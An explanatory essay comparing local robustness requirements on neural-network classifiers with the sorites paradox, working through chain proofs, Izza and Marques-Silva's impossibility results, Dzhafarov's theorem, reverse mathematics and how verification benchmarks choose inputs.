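# Local Robustness Requirements and the Sorites Paradox

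## What are a local robustness requirement and a sorites paradox?

A local robustness requirement is a condition on a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into labelled kinds. It holds when the label of a given input stays the same under every change smaller than a set amount. A sorites paradox is an ancient kind of argument that begins with a clear case of an ordinary word, such as "heap", moves away from it by steps too small to matter, and ends by applying the word to something it plainly does not fit. Robustness belongs to computer science and the sorites to the philosophy of language, but both rest on the idea that a small enough difference cannot change how something is classified.

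### Images, labels and distances

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing requirements on neural networks, uses pictures of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1. Reading the grid row by row gives a list of 784 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 784-dimensional space. This input space contains every such list, and nearly all of them look like television static.

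A classifier is a function from the input space to a finite set of labels. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) writes it as f: ℝᵐ → {1, …, k}, where m is the number of pixel values and k the number of labels. A neural network usually computes a score for each label, such as ten scores for the ten digits, and f(x) is the label with the highest score. The scores can change smoothly as the picture changes, but the label either stays the same or switches to another. The decision boundary is the set of points in input space where the label switches.

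Calling a change small requires a way to measure distance. A norm measures the size of a list of numbers, and the distance between two images x and x′ is the norm of the list of their pixel-by-pixel differences. The largest-change norm, ‖x′ − x‖∞, is the biggest change at any single pixel. The Euclidean norm, ‖x′ − x‖₂, is straight-line distance in many dimensions, computed as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The choice matters because an image that is nearer under one norm can be farther under the other. If every pixel of a 784-pixel digit changes by 0.1, the largest change is 0.1 and the Euclidean distance is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. If only one pixel changes, from black to white, both distances are 1.

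The perturbation ball around x contains every input within a chosen distance ε of x, called the radius. It is an ordinary ball under the Euclidean norm but a box under the largest-change norm, because each pixel can move up or down by as much as ε independently of the others. The sample run in the Vehicle tutorial sets ε to 0.005, slightly more than one step on a scale of 256 greys.

### The requirement

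A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, when the following holds:

for every x′: if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x).

The formula requires the classifier to give every input within ε of x the same label it gives x. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses this form. The formula has an if-part about inputs and a then-part about outputs, and checking tools handle it in those two parts. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as an input condition paired with an output condition. A checker has to establish that every input satisfying the first condition produces an output satisfying the second.

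Some researchers compare the labels in the ball with the correct label instead. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) requires every point in the ball to receive the input's given label. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, call this classification robustness. It is the more demanding condition, since a network that classifies a seven as a one throughout the ball satisfies the formula above but not this one. When the network labels x correctly, the two conditions coincide. When training a network, Casadio and colleagues prefer to compare with its own current output, which keeps the requirement for stable answers separate from the requirement for correct ones.

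*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) treats the problem geometrically, as measuring the distance from x to the nearest point of the decision boundary. If that distance is greater than ε, the ball does not touch the boundary, so the label cannot change anywhere inside it.

Engineers took up the requirement because of a discovery in the 2013 paper. Szegedy and colleagues had expected a good object recogniser to withstand tiny alterations, because a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". But for every network they studied and every sample they tried, they could construct an alteration that was hard to see and produced a wrong label. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered version "ostrich". Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and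 Szegedy, 2014) describes the alterations as "small but intentionally worst-case". A network could score well on its test images and still fail on a picture that no person could tell from one it had got right. Local robustness at x rules out that failure near x, whether the alteration comes from an attacker or a noisy sensor.

The formula needs the word "every" because random changes seldom produce an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of digits that a reader could hardly make them out, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. It got none right when the alterations were far fainter but designed to make it fail. Averages over random points in a ball are therefore a poor guide to the whole ball. Casadio and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way to recognise clothing, then tested it with a formal checker, Marabou. The correct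 label held throughout the ball for 1.5 per cent of the test images.

### The heap

The name "sorites" comes from *soros*, the Greek for heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* reports that the puzzle is usually credited to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, two do not; if two do not, three do not. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap either. The reasoning also works downwards, from the premise that a million grains make a heap to the absurd conclusion that a single grain does too.

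"Heap" is a vague predicate. A predicate is an expression that is true of some things and false of others, and a vague predicate has no clear line between the two. Standard examples are "bald", "tall", "old" and "blue". Vague predicates have borderline cases, to which they neither clearly apply nor clearly fail to apply. A man with a thin covering of hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting his hairs would not settle whether he is bald.

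A predicate can have borderline cases without having a blurred boundary, as the philosopher Crispin Wright pointed out in *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates* (1975). Wright borrows a comparison from the logician Gottlob Frege, who likened a predicate to a function that takes an object and returns True or False. A predicate with borderline cases is then a function with a gap, because it returns no value for some objects, but the gap could have exact edges. "Heap" has no exact edge, even between the definite heaps and everything else. Unlike "heap", a classifier as defined above has no gap, because it returns a label for every input, and its decision boundary is exact even if nobody has located it.

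### From walking to riding

"Pedestrian" is vague too. For example, a woman walks along a street, then pushes a bicycle beside her, then scoots with one foot on a pedal, and finally swings her leg over the saddle and rides away. She is clearly a pedestrian at the beginning and clearly not one at the end.

In *Crank v Brooks* (1980), an English court ruled on a case from the middle of this story. It held that a woman who pushes a bicycle over a crossing with both feet on the ground is a "foot passenger", with a pedestrian's right of way. According to the judgement, as quoted by the cycling blog London Cyclist, she would not have been a foot passenger if she had been using the bicycle as a scooter, with one foot on the pedal. The ruling doesn't settle whether she is one at the instant when her shoe rests on the pedal but doesn't yet bear any weight.

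Automated driving systems also have to handle people with bicycles. In 2018 a test car under automated control struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never accurately classified her as a pedestrian. Streetsblog (2019) reported that the system's label for her kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. This was probably not a failure of local robustness in the strict sense, because successive sensor readings of a moving person can differ by much more than any radius an engineer would choose.

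Suppose 1,000 pictures show the woman's progress, so closely spaced that each looks almost exactly like the next. They form a sorites series, a sequence of small steps from a clear case of a predicate to a clear non-case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the paradox requires that the series follow a dimension that decides whether the predicate applies, that neighbours differ only slightly, and that the predicate be true of the first member and false of the last. For most of the woman's journey, a suitable dimension is the share of her weight that the bicycle carries, which rises from none to all.

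### Tolerance

The argument along such a series relies on a property that Wright named tolerance. Suppose that enough change in some respect φ will turn any case of a predicate F into a non-case, as a change in the number of grains does for "heap" and a change in degree of maturity does for "child". F is tolerant with respect to φ if there is also some positive amount of change in φ that is "insufficient ever to affect the justice with which" people apply F. The tolerance principle is the claim that a predicate is tolerant in this sense.

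Wright had reasons for thinking ordinary words tolerant beyond the fact that nobody has fixed a limit. People judge heaps by a casual look, and it would be absurd if obeying an order to pour out a heap of sand required counting the grains. Childhood carries rights and expectations too important to vanish from one heartbeat to the next. Most generally, if casual observation alone decides whether a word applies, then the word must apply to both or to neither of two things that casual observation cannot tell apart. Szegedy and colleagues reasoned similarly about photographs.

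Wright also considered a rival reading, on which "heap" may have a limit that speakers have never settled, much as two neighbouring countries may have failed to agree on a frontier. The countries agree that there is a border somewhere, so it does not follow that a traveller in one country can always take one more pace towards the other without crossing it. Wright replied that the uses of words like "heap" rule this reading out, provided that speakers can discover the rules of their language by reflecting on how they use it. Since tolerance leads to contradiction, he went on to doubt that view of language. Philosophers still disagree about where the argument goes wrong, if it does.

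In its conditional form the argument spells out each step. For the 1,000 pictures it goes:

Premise 1. The woman in picture 1 is a pedestrian.

Premise 2. If the woman in picture 1 is a pedestrian, so is the woman in picture 2.

Premise 3. If the woman in picture 2 is a pedestrian, so is the woman in picture 3.

(and so on, one premise for each further picture)

Premise 1,000. If the woman in picture 999 is a pedestrian, so is the woman in picture 1,000.

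Conclusion. The woman in picture 1,000, who is riding a bicycle, is a pedestrian.

The only rule of inference is modus ponens, which lets one infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B", and the argument applies it 999 times. Premise 1 is beyond dispute, and every other premise is an instance of tolerance. Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, explains why this version is so hard to resolve: it replaces the general principle with a finite list of premises, so one ought to be able to find the mistake in the list, but it seems that nobody can.

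### The two formulas side by side

Dean and Sanders (2025), in *From real analysis to the sorites paradox via Reverse Mathematics*, write tolerance as a formula. Their example is a line of men, the shortest 1.2 metres tall and each a millimetre taller than the man in front, along which "short" seems to carry over from man to man until it reaches somebody of 2.2 metres. With φ for measured height and c for the millimetre, and the lettering slightly simplified, the formula stands beside local robustness like this:

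Local robustness at x: for every x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x).

Tolerance of F: for every a and b, if |φ(a) − φ(b)| ≤ c and a is F, then b is F.

| Part | Local robustness | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Thing already judged | input x | object a |
| Its neighbour | any input x′ | any object b |
| Measure of difference | norm of x′ − x | difference in φ, such as height |
| Amount too small to matter | radius ε | c, such as one millimetre |
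| Verdict that carries over | the label f(x) | that F applies |
| Where it holds | at one stated x | at every a |

When tolerance covers all pairs, its "then" part has the same effect as the one in robustness, even though tolerance passes on only the verdict "F" and robustness passes on whichever label x has. Suppose that a is not F and b is within c of a. If b were F, applying tolerance from b to a would make a F too, so b is not F. Neighbours therefore always share a verdict, as they do for a robust classifier with the labels "pedestrian" and "not pedestrian".

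The last row of the table shows a difference between local robustness and tolerance. Local robustness concerns the surroundings of one input that an engineer has picked, and many classifiers have it at many inputs. Tolerance corresponds to robustness everywhere, which requires a classifier that always gives a label to be locally robust at every possible input, with one fixed radius. No classifier that uses two labels can achieve this.

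The two formulas also differ in that tolerance is a claim about what a word means, while robustness is a requirement engineers place on a function they are building. Engineers can choose to require less, whereas the truth of tolerance doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Casadio and colleagues give a reason to require less. A data set may contain "uncertain" images, for which a small perturbation ideally should change the class. If there are many of them, training a network to keep the same label around each one could make it much less accurate. A photograph of the woman just as her foot settles on the pedal would be such an image.

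## Can a classifier with two labels be robust at every input?

A classifier with two labels cannot be robust at every input if small steps lead from each input to every other. The proof applies the sorites argument to a function instead of a word, which makes the argument much less mysterious. Nobody seems able to identify the false premise in the long list about "pedestrian", but at least one premise in the matching list about a classifier is definitely false, and a short program can find a false one.

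### The chain

Suppose that a classifier f labels every input, is robust everywhere with radius ε, and labels photograph a as "pedestrian" and photograph b as "cyclist". These assumptions lead to a contradiction in five steps.

1. Let D be the distance ‖b − a‖, and let n be the smallest whole number that is at least D/ε.
2. Cut the straight line from a to b into n equal steps. The cutting points, ends included, are z₀ = a, z₁, z₂ and so on up to zₙ = b, with zₖ = a + (k/n)(b − a).
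3. Neighbouring points are D/n apart, and D/n is at most ε. Each point therefore lies in the perturbation ball around the one before it.
4. Local robustness at z₀ gives f(z₁) = f(z₀). Local robustness at z₁ gives f(z₂) = f(z₁), and so on along the line as far as f(zₙ) = f(zₙ₋₁).
5. Together these equations give f(b) = f(a), so b has the label "pedestrian". But f labels b "cyclist".

Step 4 corresponds to the repeated modus ponens in the sorites. Since a and b have different labels, at least one equation in that step must be false, so some neighbours zₖ and zₖ₊₁ have different labels. Distance is the same in both directions, so each of these points lies in the ball around the other, and both fail the requirement. Retraining the network so that the label changes at a different link makes a different pair fail.

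A program can use repeated halving to find a link where the label changes. Suppose the chain has 1,000 pictures. The program labels the middle one. If that label matches the first picture's, a change must occur in the second half; otherwise, one must occur in the first half. Repeating this on that half reduces the 999 links to one in at most ten halvings.

The proof does not depend on how f works. It could be a neural network, a decision tree or a table of random labels. The number of labels does not matter either. If f labels the pictures between pedestrian and cyclist "unknown object", the program may find a link where the label changes from "pedestrian" to "unknown object", and both ends of that link fail in the same way.

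The intermediate images are blends of the two photographs, so the halfway image looks like a double exposure rather than a woman with one foot on a pedal. Real photographs of her journey would make a worse chain, because some pixels would change from nearly white to nearly black between consecutive pictures, for example where a dark sleeve moves across a bright wall. Blending avoids such jumps, and every blend is a possible input because an average of two permitted brightnesses is also permitted. Engineers may want to exclude blends from the requirement, but robustness at every input includes them.

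### Counting the steps

An ordinary image file stores each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, which takes 8 bits. Dividing by 255 puts these numbers on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, a radius of 8/255, a common choice in research on colour photographs, lets every pixel change by up to 8 levels under the largest-change norm. We can turn one image into another by moving each pixel 8 levels towards its target at every step and stopping it when it arrives. No pixel has to move more than 255 levels. Thirty-one steps cover 248 levels and one more covers the remaining 7, so any two 8-bit images are at most 32 steps apart. The pixels stay at whole levels throughout, so every image in the chain could be an ordinary file.

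This count doesn't depend on the size of the pictures, because all the pixels change at once. At ε = 0.4, or 102 levels, the chain is even shorter. A black pixel can go to 102, then 204, then 255, so any two images are at most three steps apart. Nobody would overlook a change of 102 levels across a picture, so Wright's reasons for thinking that words are tolerant of tiny changes don't support a step of this size. The proof still works, because it needs only the requirement, whether or not the requirement is reasonable.

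The proof doesn't need robustness at every image in the chain. Local robustness at z₁ already makes z₀, z₁ and z₂ share a label, since both neighbours of z₁ lie in its ball. In a chain of 32 steps, robustness at the 16 odd-numbered images would force a and b to have the same label. In a chain of three steps, which is long enough at ε = 0.4, robustness at the two middle images is enough. So if f calls one picture a pedestrian and another a cyclist, it must fail the requirement at at least one of two easily computed blends of them. At ε = 0.5, with brightnesses that can take any value from 0 to 1, the ball around a uniform mid-grey picture contains every image, so a classifier that is locally robust there gives every image the same label.

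A smaller radius makes the chain longer but doesn't break it. The Vehicle tutorial's radius of 0.005 lets each pixel of an 8-bit image change by one brightness level per step, so the chain needs at most 255 steps. Under the Euclidean norm, the number of steps also depends on the number of pixels. An all-black digit image of 784 pixels is 28 away from an all-white one, so a radius of 0.5 gives 56 steps if brightness can take any value.

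For real-valued inputs, any radius ε above zero leads to the contradiction, because D/ε is finite however small ε is. With a radius of one millionth, a chain between two images needs at most a million steps under the largest-change norm. For inputs on a grid, the contradiction arises only if ε is at least the grid spacing. Two different 8-bit images differ by at least 1/255, or about 0.0039, at some pixel, so if ε is 0.003, the ball around an image contains no other 8-bit image and every classifier is robust at every image. When ε equals the grid spacing, all the pixels can change together under the largest-change norm. Under the Euclidean norm, they may have to change one at a time, by one level per step, so a chain between two digit images can need 255 × 784 = 199,920 steps.

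Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, state the same condition for discrete inputs. They also consider features with no natural scale, such as blood group, where distance is the number of features that differ. No feature can then change within a radius below 1, but the negative results hold again at a radius of 1. They tested binarised neural networks, whose internal values can each be only one of two numbers, at that radius and found counterexamples to robustness every time.

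### One feature and one boundary

Izza and Marques-Silva prove three propositions about classifiers with real-valued inputs that use at least two labels. According to Proposition 2, no such classifier is globally robust, meaning robust at every input, whatever the radius. According to Proposition 3, every such classifier has an input at which it isn't locally robust, whatever the radius. According to Proposition 4, nobody can certify such a classifier. Izza and Marques-Silva quote their definition of certification from earlier researchers, who require that for any input one can easily obtain a guarantee that the prediction is constant "within some set around" that input, often a ball. They use Proposition 4 to harshly criticize existing robustness certificates.

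The chain shows that each radius has a failing input, but that input may be different for a smaller radius. Proposition 3 goes further because it concerns a single input that fails at every radius, however small.

Their running example illustrates the failure. It has one feature, a number x, and five training points: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 with label 1. Training on these points with a standard software library produced the score 0.93199x − 0.64736. The classifier gives label 1 when the score is zero or more and label 0 otherwise, so the boundary is at about x = 0.6946. It labels all five training points correctly.

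At ε = 0.1, the chain from 0.4 to 0.7 runs through 0.5 and 0.6:

| Input x | Score | Label | Distance to the boundary | Locally robust at ε = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.275 | 0 | 0.295 | yes |
| 0.5 | −0.181 | 0 | 0.195 | yes |
| 0.6 | −0.088 | 0 | 0.095 | no |
| 0.7 | +0.005 | 1 | 0.005 | no |

The label changes between 0.6 and 0.7, and both inputs fail at radius 0.1. So does every other input within 0.1 of the boundary, from roughly 0.595 to 0.795. A check of only the five training points would pass for any radius below 0.0054, the distance from 0.7 to the boundary. No radius works at the boundary, because the score there is exactly zero, which gives label 1, and every smaller input has label 0.

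### The missing step

The proof of Proposition 2 uses a straight line between two inputs with different labels, and the same proof covers the other two propositions. Izza and Marques-Silva pick a point z on the line with one label on one side and the other label on the other. They claim that such a point must exist, because otherwise the classifier would be constant along the line. This is clearly true for the one-feature classifier. But in general the label could switch infinitely often along the line, and then it isn't obvious that any single point is non-robust at every radius.

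A standard property of the real numbers completes the argument. Any nonempty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound, the smallest number that no member exceeds. Let t number the points on the line, from t = 0 at a to t = 1 at b. Let T be the set of each t such that every point from 0 up to and including t has the same label as a. T contains 0 but not 1, because b has a different label. Let s be the least upper bound of T. There are two cases.

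- If the point at s has a's label, then so does every point before it, and s itself belongs to T, so s is less than 1. Points with another label must then lie beyond s, as close to it as one likes. If they didn't, T would reach further than s.
- If the point at s has some other label, then s is greater than 0. Members of T lie below s as close to it as one likes, and all of these have a's label.

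In both cases, every ball around the point at s contains points with different labels, so f isn't locally robust there at any radius. The argument works for any number of labels and however often the label switches back and forth.

Proposition 3 does require a line without holes. Suppose the only possible inputs were fractions between 1 and 2, and f gave label 0 to those whose square is less than 2 and label 1 to the rest. The boundary would fall at √2, which isn't a fraction. Every fraction is some distance from √2, so f would be locally robust at every input, with a radius that depends on the input, and Proposition 3 would be false. Robustness at every input with one fixed radius would still be impossible, because a chain can be built from fractions alone.

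Proposition 4 therefore needs the least upper bound as well. The quoted definition lets the set around x vary in size between inputs, and the chain doesn't rule out a radius that shrinks as x nears the boundary. Starting at 0.4 and repeatedly moving half of the remaining distance to the boundary gives 0.547, 0.621 and 0.658, but never reaches the boundary. Only an input on the boundary itself is certain to violate the definition, assuming that the set around that input extends in every direction, as a ball does.

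### A theorem without vague words

Damir Dzhafarov and Ehtibar Dzhafarov have found a form of the result that applies to far more than classifiers. In *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making* (2015), they set aside whether a thing really is a heap and ask how some system responds to it. The system may be a person answering questions, but it needn't be alive or use language. One of their examples is a big, rusty two-pan balance. The stimulus is the weight in the right-hand pan, and the response is the way the balance tips.

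They make three assumptions. The first, *supervenience*, is that the system always responds to the same stimulus in the same way, so its response is a function π of the stimulus. The other two, *tolerance* and *connectedness*, depend on a notion of closeness defined by sets of stimuli rather than by distances. Each stimulus x has at least one vicinity, which is a set of stimuli that contains x. For example, the only vicinity of a sand formation might be the set of all formations one can make from it by adding or removing at most one grain. The system is tolerant if every stimulus has a vicinity on which π is constant. Two stimuli are connected if, however one picks a vicinity for every stimulus, a finite chain of the picked vicinities, each overlapping the next, leads from one of the two to the other. The connectedness assumption is that the system responds differently to some pair of connected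 stimuli.

The theorem, as stated in *A note on the reverse mathematics of the sorites* (Dzhafarov, 2016), is that if a and b are connected and π(a) ≠ π(b), then some stimulus x has no vicinity on which π is constant. The proof resembles the chain argument. Suppose every stimulus had a vicinity on which π is constant, and pick one such vicinity for each. Since a and b are connected, a finite chain of these vicinities leads from a to b. If the vicinities picked for x₀ and x₁ are neighbours in the chain, they share a stimulus w, which gets the same response as both x₀ and x₁, so x₀ and x₁ get the same response. Repeating this along the chain gives π(a) = π(b), which contradicts the assumption.

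For a classifier, π is f. If each input has just one vicinity, its ball of radius ε, the theorem implies that the classifier can't be robust at every input. If each input has a vicinity for every positive radius, and the inputs fill a line, the theorem implies Proposition 3. The theorem doesn't involve words, vague or precise, so an engineer can't avoid these results by replacing "pedestrian" with something precise. A classifier that detects whether a picture's average brightness exceeds 0.5 involves no vagueness, but it still isn't robust at its boundary.

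Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov use half-open intervals to show how a classifier can be tolerant without contradiction. Suppose that the vicinities of a number x are the intervals [x, x + ε) for every ε > 0. The one-feature classifier is tolerant with these vicinities. Below the boundary, a short enough interval stays below it, and from the boundary upwards every interval has label 1 throughout. No contradiction arises, because no two different numbers are connected in this system of vicinities. The example requires intervals that are one-sided and can be arbitrarily short. If ε were fixed, the interval of a number just below the boundary would cross it.

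The authors also explain why people accept tolerance so readily. Their invented character Max classifies numbers from 0 to 1 as "close to 1" or "not close to 1". He always gives the same answer to the same number, and if he calls a number close to 1, he also calls every larger number close to 1. So he has a boundary v. An observer can find v to any precision by asking him about a series of numbers, each chosen to halve the interval that could contain v. But nobody can give a reason why v should be 3/4 rather than 3001/4000. The authors think people notice that they can't justify any particular boundary and wrongly conclude that there can't be one. Similarly, any boundary between 0.4 and 0.7 would let the one-feature classifier sort its five training points correctly, and the training procedure put the boundary at 0.6946.

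It is less clear whether the theorem settles the original paradox. A philosopher can reply that "pedestrian" doesn't determine a function, since there may be no fact about whether it applies to borderline cases. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov anticipate part of this reply. They argue that if a predicate had definite truth values, a competent and honest speaker's answers would track them and so obey the theorem. The philosopher can still deny that "pedestrian" has definite truth values. That doesn't help an engineer whose classifier always returns a label, because the classifier is a function whether or not the word determines one.

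### Continuous and topological versions

In a 2010 article called "A topological sorites", the philosophers Zach Weber and Mark Colyvan had already given a continuous version of the paradox, which replaces the list of premises with a smooth range, such as every height from 1.2 to 2.2 metres. In outline, suppose that "short" applies at the bottom and not at the top, and that whatever verdict holds at heights arbitrarily close to a given height also holds at that height. Let s be the least upper bound of the heights up to which every man is short. Short men have heights arbitrarily close to s, so a man of height s is short. Men who aren't short also have heights arbitrarily close to s, so he also isn't short. The contradiction arises at one height, without counting steps, and the argument uses the least upper bound in the same way as the proof of Proposition 3.

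Their topological version also needs no ordering. Dean (2022), in *On the reverse philosophy of the sorites paradox*, gives "game" as its example, presumably because no single scale leads from games to things that aren't games. The version relies on the theorem that every locally constant function on a connected space is constant. A function is locally constant if each point has an open set around it on which the function doesn't change. A space is connected if it can't be split into two non-empty open parts, where a part is open if every point in it has some room around it that also belongs to the part. (This is the usual mathematical meaning of "connected", and Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov use a related one.) To prove the theorem, pick a label that the function gives to some point. The points with that label form an open part, because each has room around it with the same label. The remaining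 points form an open part for the same reason. The two parts make up the whole space, so the second must be empty.

For a classifier, "locally constant" means locally robust at every input, with a radius that may differ from input to input. The space of all lists of 784 brightnesses between 0 and 1 is connected, so no classifier that uses two labels on it is locally robust at every input, even if the radii can be arbitrarily small.

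Rizza (2013), in *Deconstructing a topological sorites*, objects to the lesson that Weber and Colyvan draw. He suggests that their argument can support the claim that sorites-type paradoxes "cannot arise in a cohesive environment". One possible argument for this uses the theorem that a predicate with both cases and non-cases in a connected space isn't locally constant there. The theorem proves that tolerance is false in such a space, so there is no reason to assume it, and without tolerance there is no paradox. This is convincing for classifiers, since nobody needs to believe that a classifier is robust everywhere. It is less convincing for ordinary words, because there were independent reasons to accept tolerance, and a proof that it can't be true doesn't show what is wrong with those reasons.

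Proving these versions takes axioms of different strengths. Reverse mathematics is a branch of logic that measures how strong the axioms must be to prove a given theorem. It usually starts from a weak system called RCA₀, which guarantees the existence of sets that a program can compute. A much stronger system, ACA₀, also guarantees the existence of many sets that no program can compute, such as the set of all programs that eventually stop. WKL₀ is between the two in strength. It adds to RCA₀ the axiom that every infinite tree of yes-or-no choices contains an infinite path.

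Dzhafarov shows that the theorem above, that connectedness rules out tolerance, is equivalent to ACA₀ over RCA₀. Choosing a vicinity on which π is constant can require inspecting infinitely many stimuli, which no program can do in general. The reverse formulation, that tolerance rules out connectedness, is provable in RCA₀ alone. The proof starts from π and defines the vicinity of each stimulus as the set of all stimuli that get the same response, so no search is needed.

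Dean and Sanders extended this kind of analysis in 2025. They traced the ordinary premise-by-premise argument for measured words like "short" to a theorem, provable in RCA₀, about assigning numbers to magnitudes. In their analysis, the continuous sorites depends on the existence of least upper bounds, and therefore on ACA₀. A third form, which they call the covering sorites, depends on the Heine–Borel theorem, and therefore on WKL₀. By that theorem, if open intervals cover a closed stretch of the line, then finitely many of them cover it. In the covering sorites, the verdict is constant on each interval, and these finitely many intervals overlap in a chain from one end of the stretch to the other.

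Dean concludes that anyone who presents such an argument as valid accepts its mathematical assumptions, which they are free to reject instead. Someone who accepts only computable numbers can reject the continuous sorites, because some bounded sequences that a program can generate have no computable least upper bound. An engineer gains little from rejecting it, because the chain with a fixed radius needs only finitely many steps and the inputs are already numbers, so no theorem is needed to provide a numerical scale.

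| Version | What must hold of the labels | What must hold of the inputs | No contradiction arises if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | one fixed radius ε works at every input | steps of at most ε join two inputs with different labels | a gap wider than ε, or a grid step larger than ε, separates the labels |
| Boundary point and continuous sorites | each input has some radius of its own | an unbroken line of real numbers joins the two | the line has a hole at the boundary, as with fractions and √2 |
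| Topological sorites | each input has an open set of its own | the space is connected | the space splits into open parts with one label each |
| Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov | each input has some vicinity with one label | overlapping chains exist for every choice of vicinities | the vicinities fail to connect the labels, as with shrinking one-sided intervals |

We can add the gap from the table's top row to the one-feature example. Suppose x could only be a number from 0 to 0.4 or from 0.7 to 1.0. The boundary would lie in the gap, and the classifier would be locally robust at every possible input for any radius below 0.3.

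### Random labels and small changes of score

All four versions assume that the input fixes the label. A classifier that chooses its label at random violates this assumption, and Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov argue that tolerance can't be stated for such a classifier. An input is closer to itself than to anything else, so if the same photograph can be labelled "pedestrian" now and "cyclist" a minute later, requiring its neighbours to have the same label makes no sense.

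Choosing labels at random doesn't avoid the problem. The character Zora says "close to 1" with a probability p(x) that is 0 at x = 0, is 1 at x = 1 and never decreases in between. Since p(x) depends only on x, the theorem applies to it, and p can't be constant around every number. It can still rise so gradually that no small step makes a noticeable difference. But if someone rounds her probabilities, reporting "close to 1" whenever p(x) is at least one half, the labels have a sharp boundary again, as Max's do. A label can also depend on earlier inputs, for instance when a system labels a person partly from previous video frames. The proof still applies if the whole clip is counted as the input.

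A classifier may also refuse to give a label. If a refusal doesn't count as a change of label, the chain can pass from "pedestrian" to a refusal and then to "cyclist" without breaking the rule at any link.

Another option is to require only that the score change little between nearby inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva discuss a definition of this kind, which the developers of the checking tool Reluplex used. It requires the outputs to differ by at most δ whenever two inputs are within ε of each other. A classifier can meet this requirement at every input, because small differences can add up along a chain. The one-feature classifier meets it with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.094, since its score never changes by more than 0.0932 when x changes by 0.1. Izza and Marques-Silva object that a small difference in output can still change the class. When x goes from 0.7 to 0.6, the score falls from +0.005 to −0.088,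 which is within the permitted δ, but the label changes from 1 to 0.

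## Does checking only chosen inputs escape the paradox?

Checking only chosen inputs avoids the contradiction, provided that the perturbation balls around inputs with different labels don't overlap. The chain argument needs the label to carry over at every link, but an engineer who requires local robustness at a few hundred photographs hasn't required it at the blends between them. Similarly, someone can accept that picture 2 of the woman's journey shows a pedestrian if picture 1 does, without accepting the same for pictures 500 and 501. The value of this defence depends on which inputs engineers choose and how closely the classifier's later inputs resemble them.

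### How engineers choose the inputs

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a yearly contest between programs that try to prove or refute requirements on neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, which had 13 tools and 3,618 problems. Each problem, or "instance", combines one network, one specification and a time limit. The paper gives the example of a digit classifier with one input image and one radius ε.

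Researchers who propose image benchmarks usually pick images at random from a standard test set, and many then filter them. For a benchmark based on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour pictures in 100 classes, the researchers picked 100 test images for each of two networks, leaving out those that a fast, simple method could already verify. They kept some images with adversarial examples, about 18 per cent of the instances, to catch tools that claim false proofs. For a benchmark of vision transformers, a more complicated kind of network, the same team also left out images for which an attack at radius 1/255 had succeeded. The traffic-sign benchmark has three random test images for each of three networks, with five radii for each image. In the filtered benchmarks, the share of instances that a tool proves robust is not an estimate of how often a network is robust.

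Some benchmarks do cover every input. In one called cersyve, networks are supposed to guarantee that a controlled system stays safe, and a tool must prove two inequalities for every state of the system within fixed bounds. This requirement doesn't lead to a sorites, because the inequalities don't require neighbouring states to share a label.

### What a certificate covers

Izza and Marques-Silva object to checking a sample of inputs. They conclude from Proposition 3 that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so". A classifier passes by luck if the random sample misses all the inputs at which it isn't locally robust, and fails otherwise.

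However, their own definition makes local robustness relative to a stated input. A sound proof that the label is constant around a particular photograph remains sound when somebody finds a failure elsewhere. For example, the one-feature classifier, with its boundary at about 0.6946, is locally robust at all five training points for ε = 0.005. A chain from 0.4 to 0.7 with steps of 0.005 has 60 links. The certificate at 0.4 covers the link from 0.4 to 0.405, and the certificate at 0.7 covers the link from 0.695 to 0.7. No certificate covers the other 58 links, and the label changes on one of them, between 0.690 and 0.695, right next to the certified ball around 0.7. All five certificates are true, but they don't imply that 0.4 and 0.7 have the same label.

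The objection works against someone who reads the five certificates as covering every number. Izza and Marques-Silva point out, just after Proposition 3, that proving robustness at selected points does not prove it at all points. Readers can easily make this mistake when a brochure calls a network "certified robust" without mentioning any inputs.

Rounding adds a smaller complication, because many proofs concern a network that computes with exact real numbers, while actual computers round them. Two programs can therefore give different answers for an input very close to the boundary. In 2026 the VNN-COMP organisers recomputed every claimed counterexample with the same software. If a counterexample met the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it received full points, but the organisers didn't use it to penalise a tool that claimed to have proved that no counterexample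 existed.

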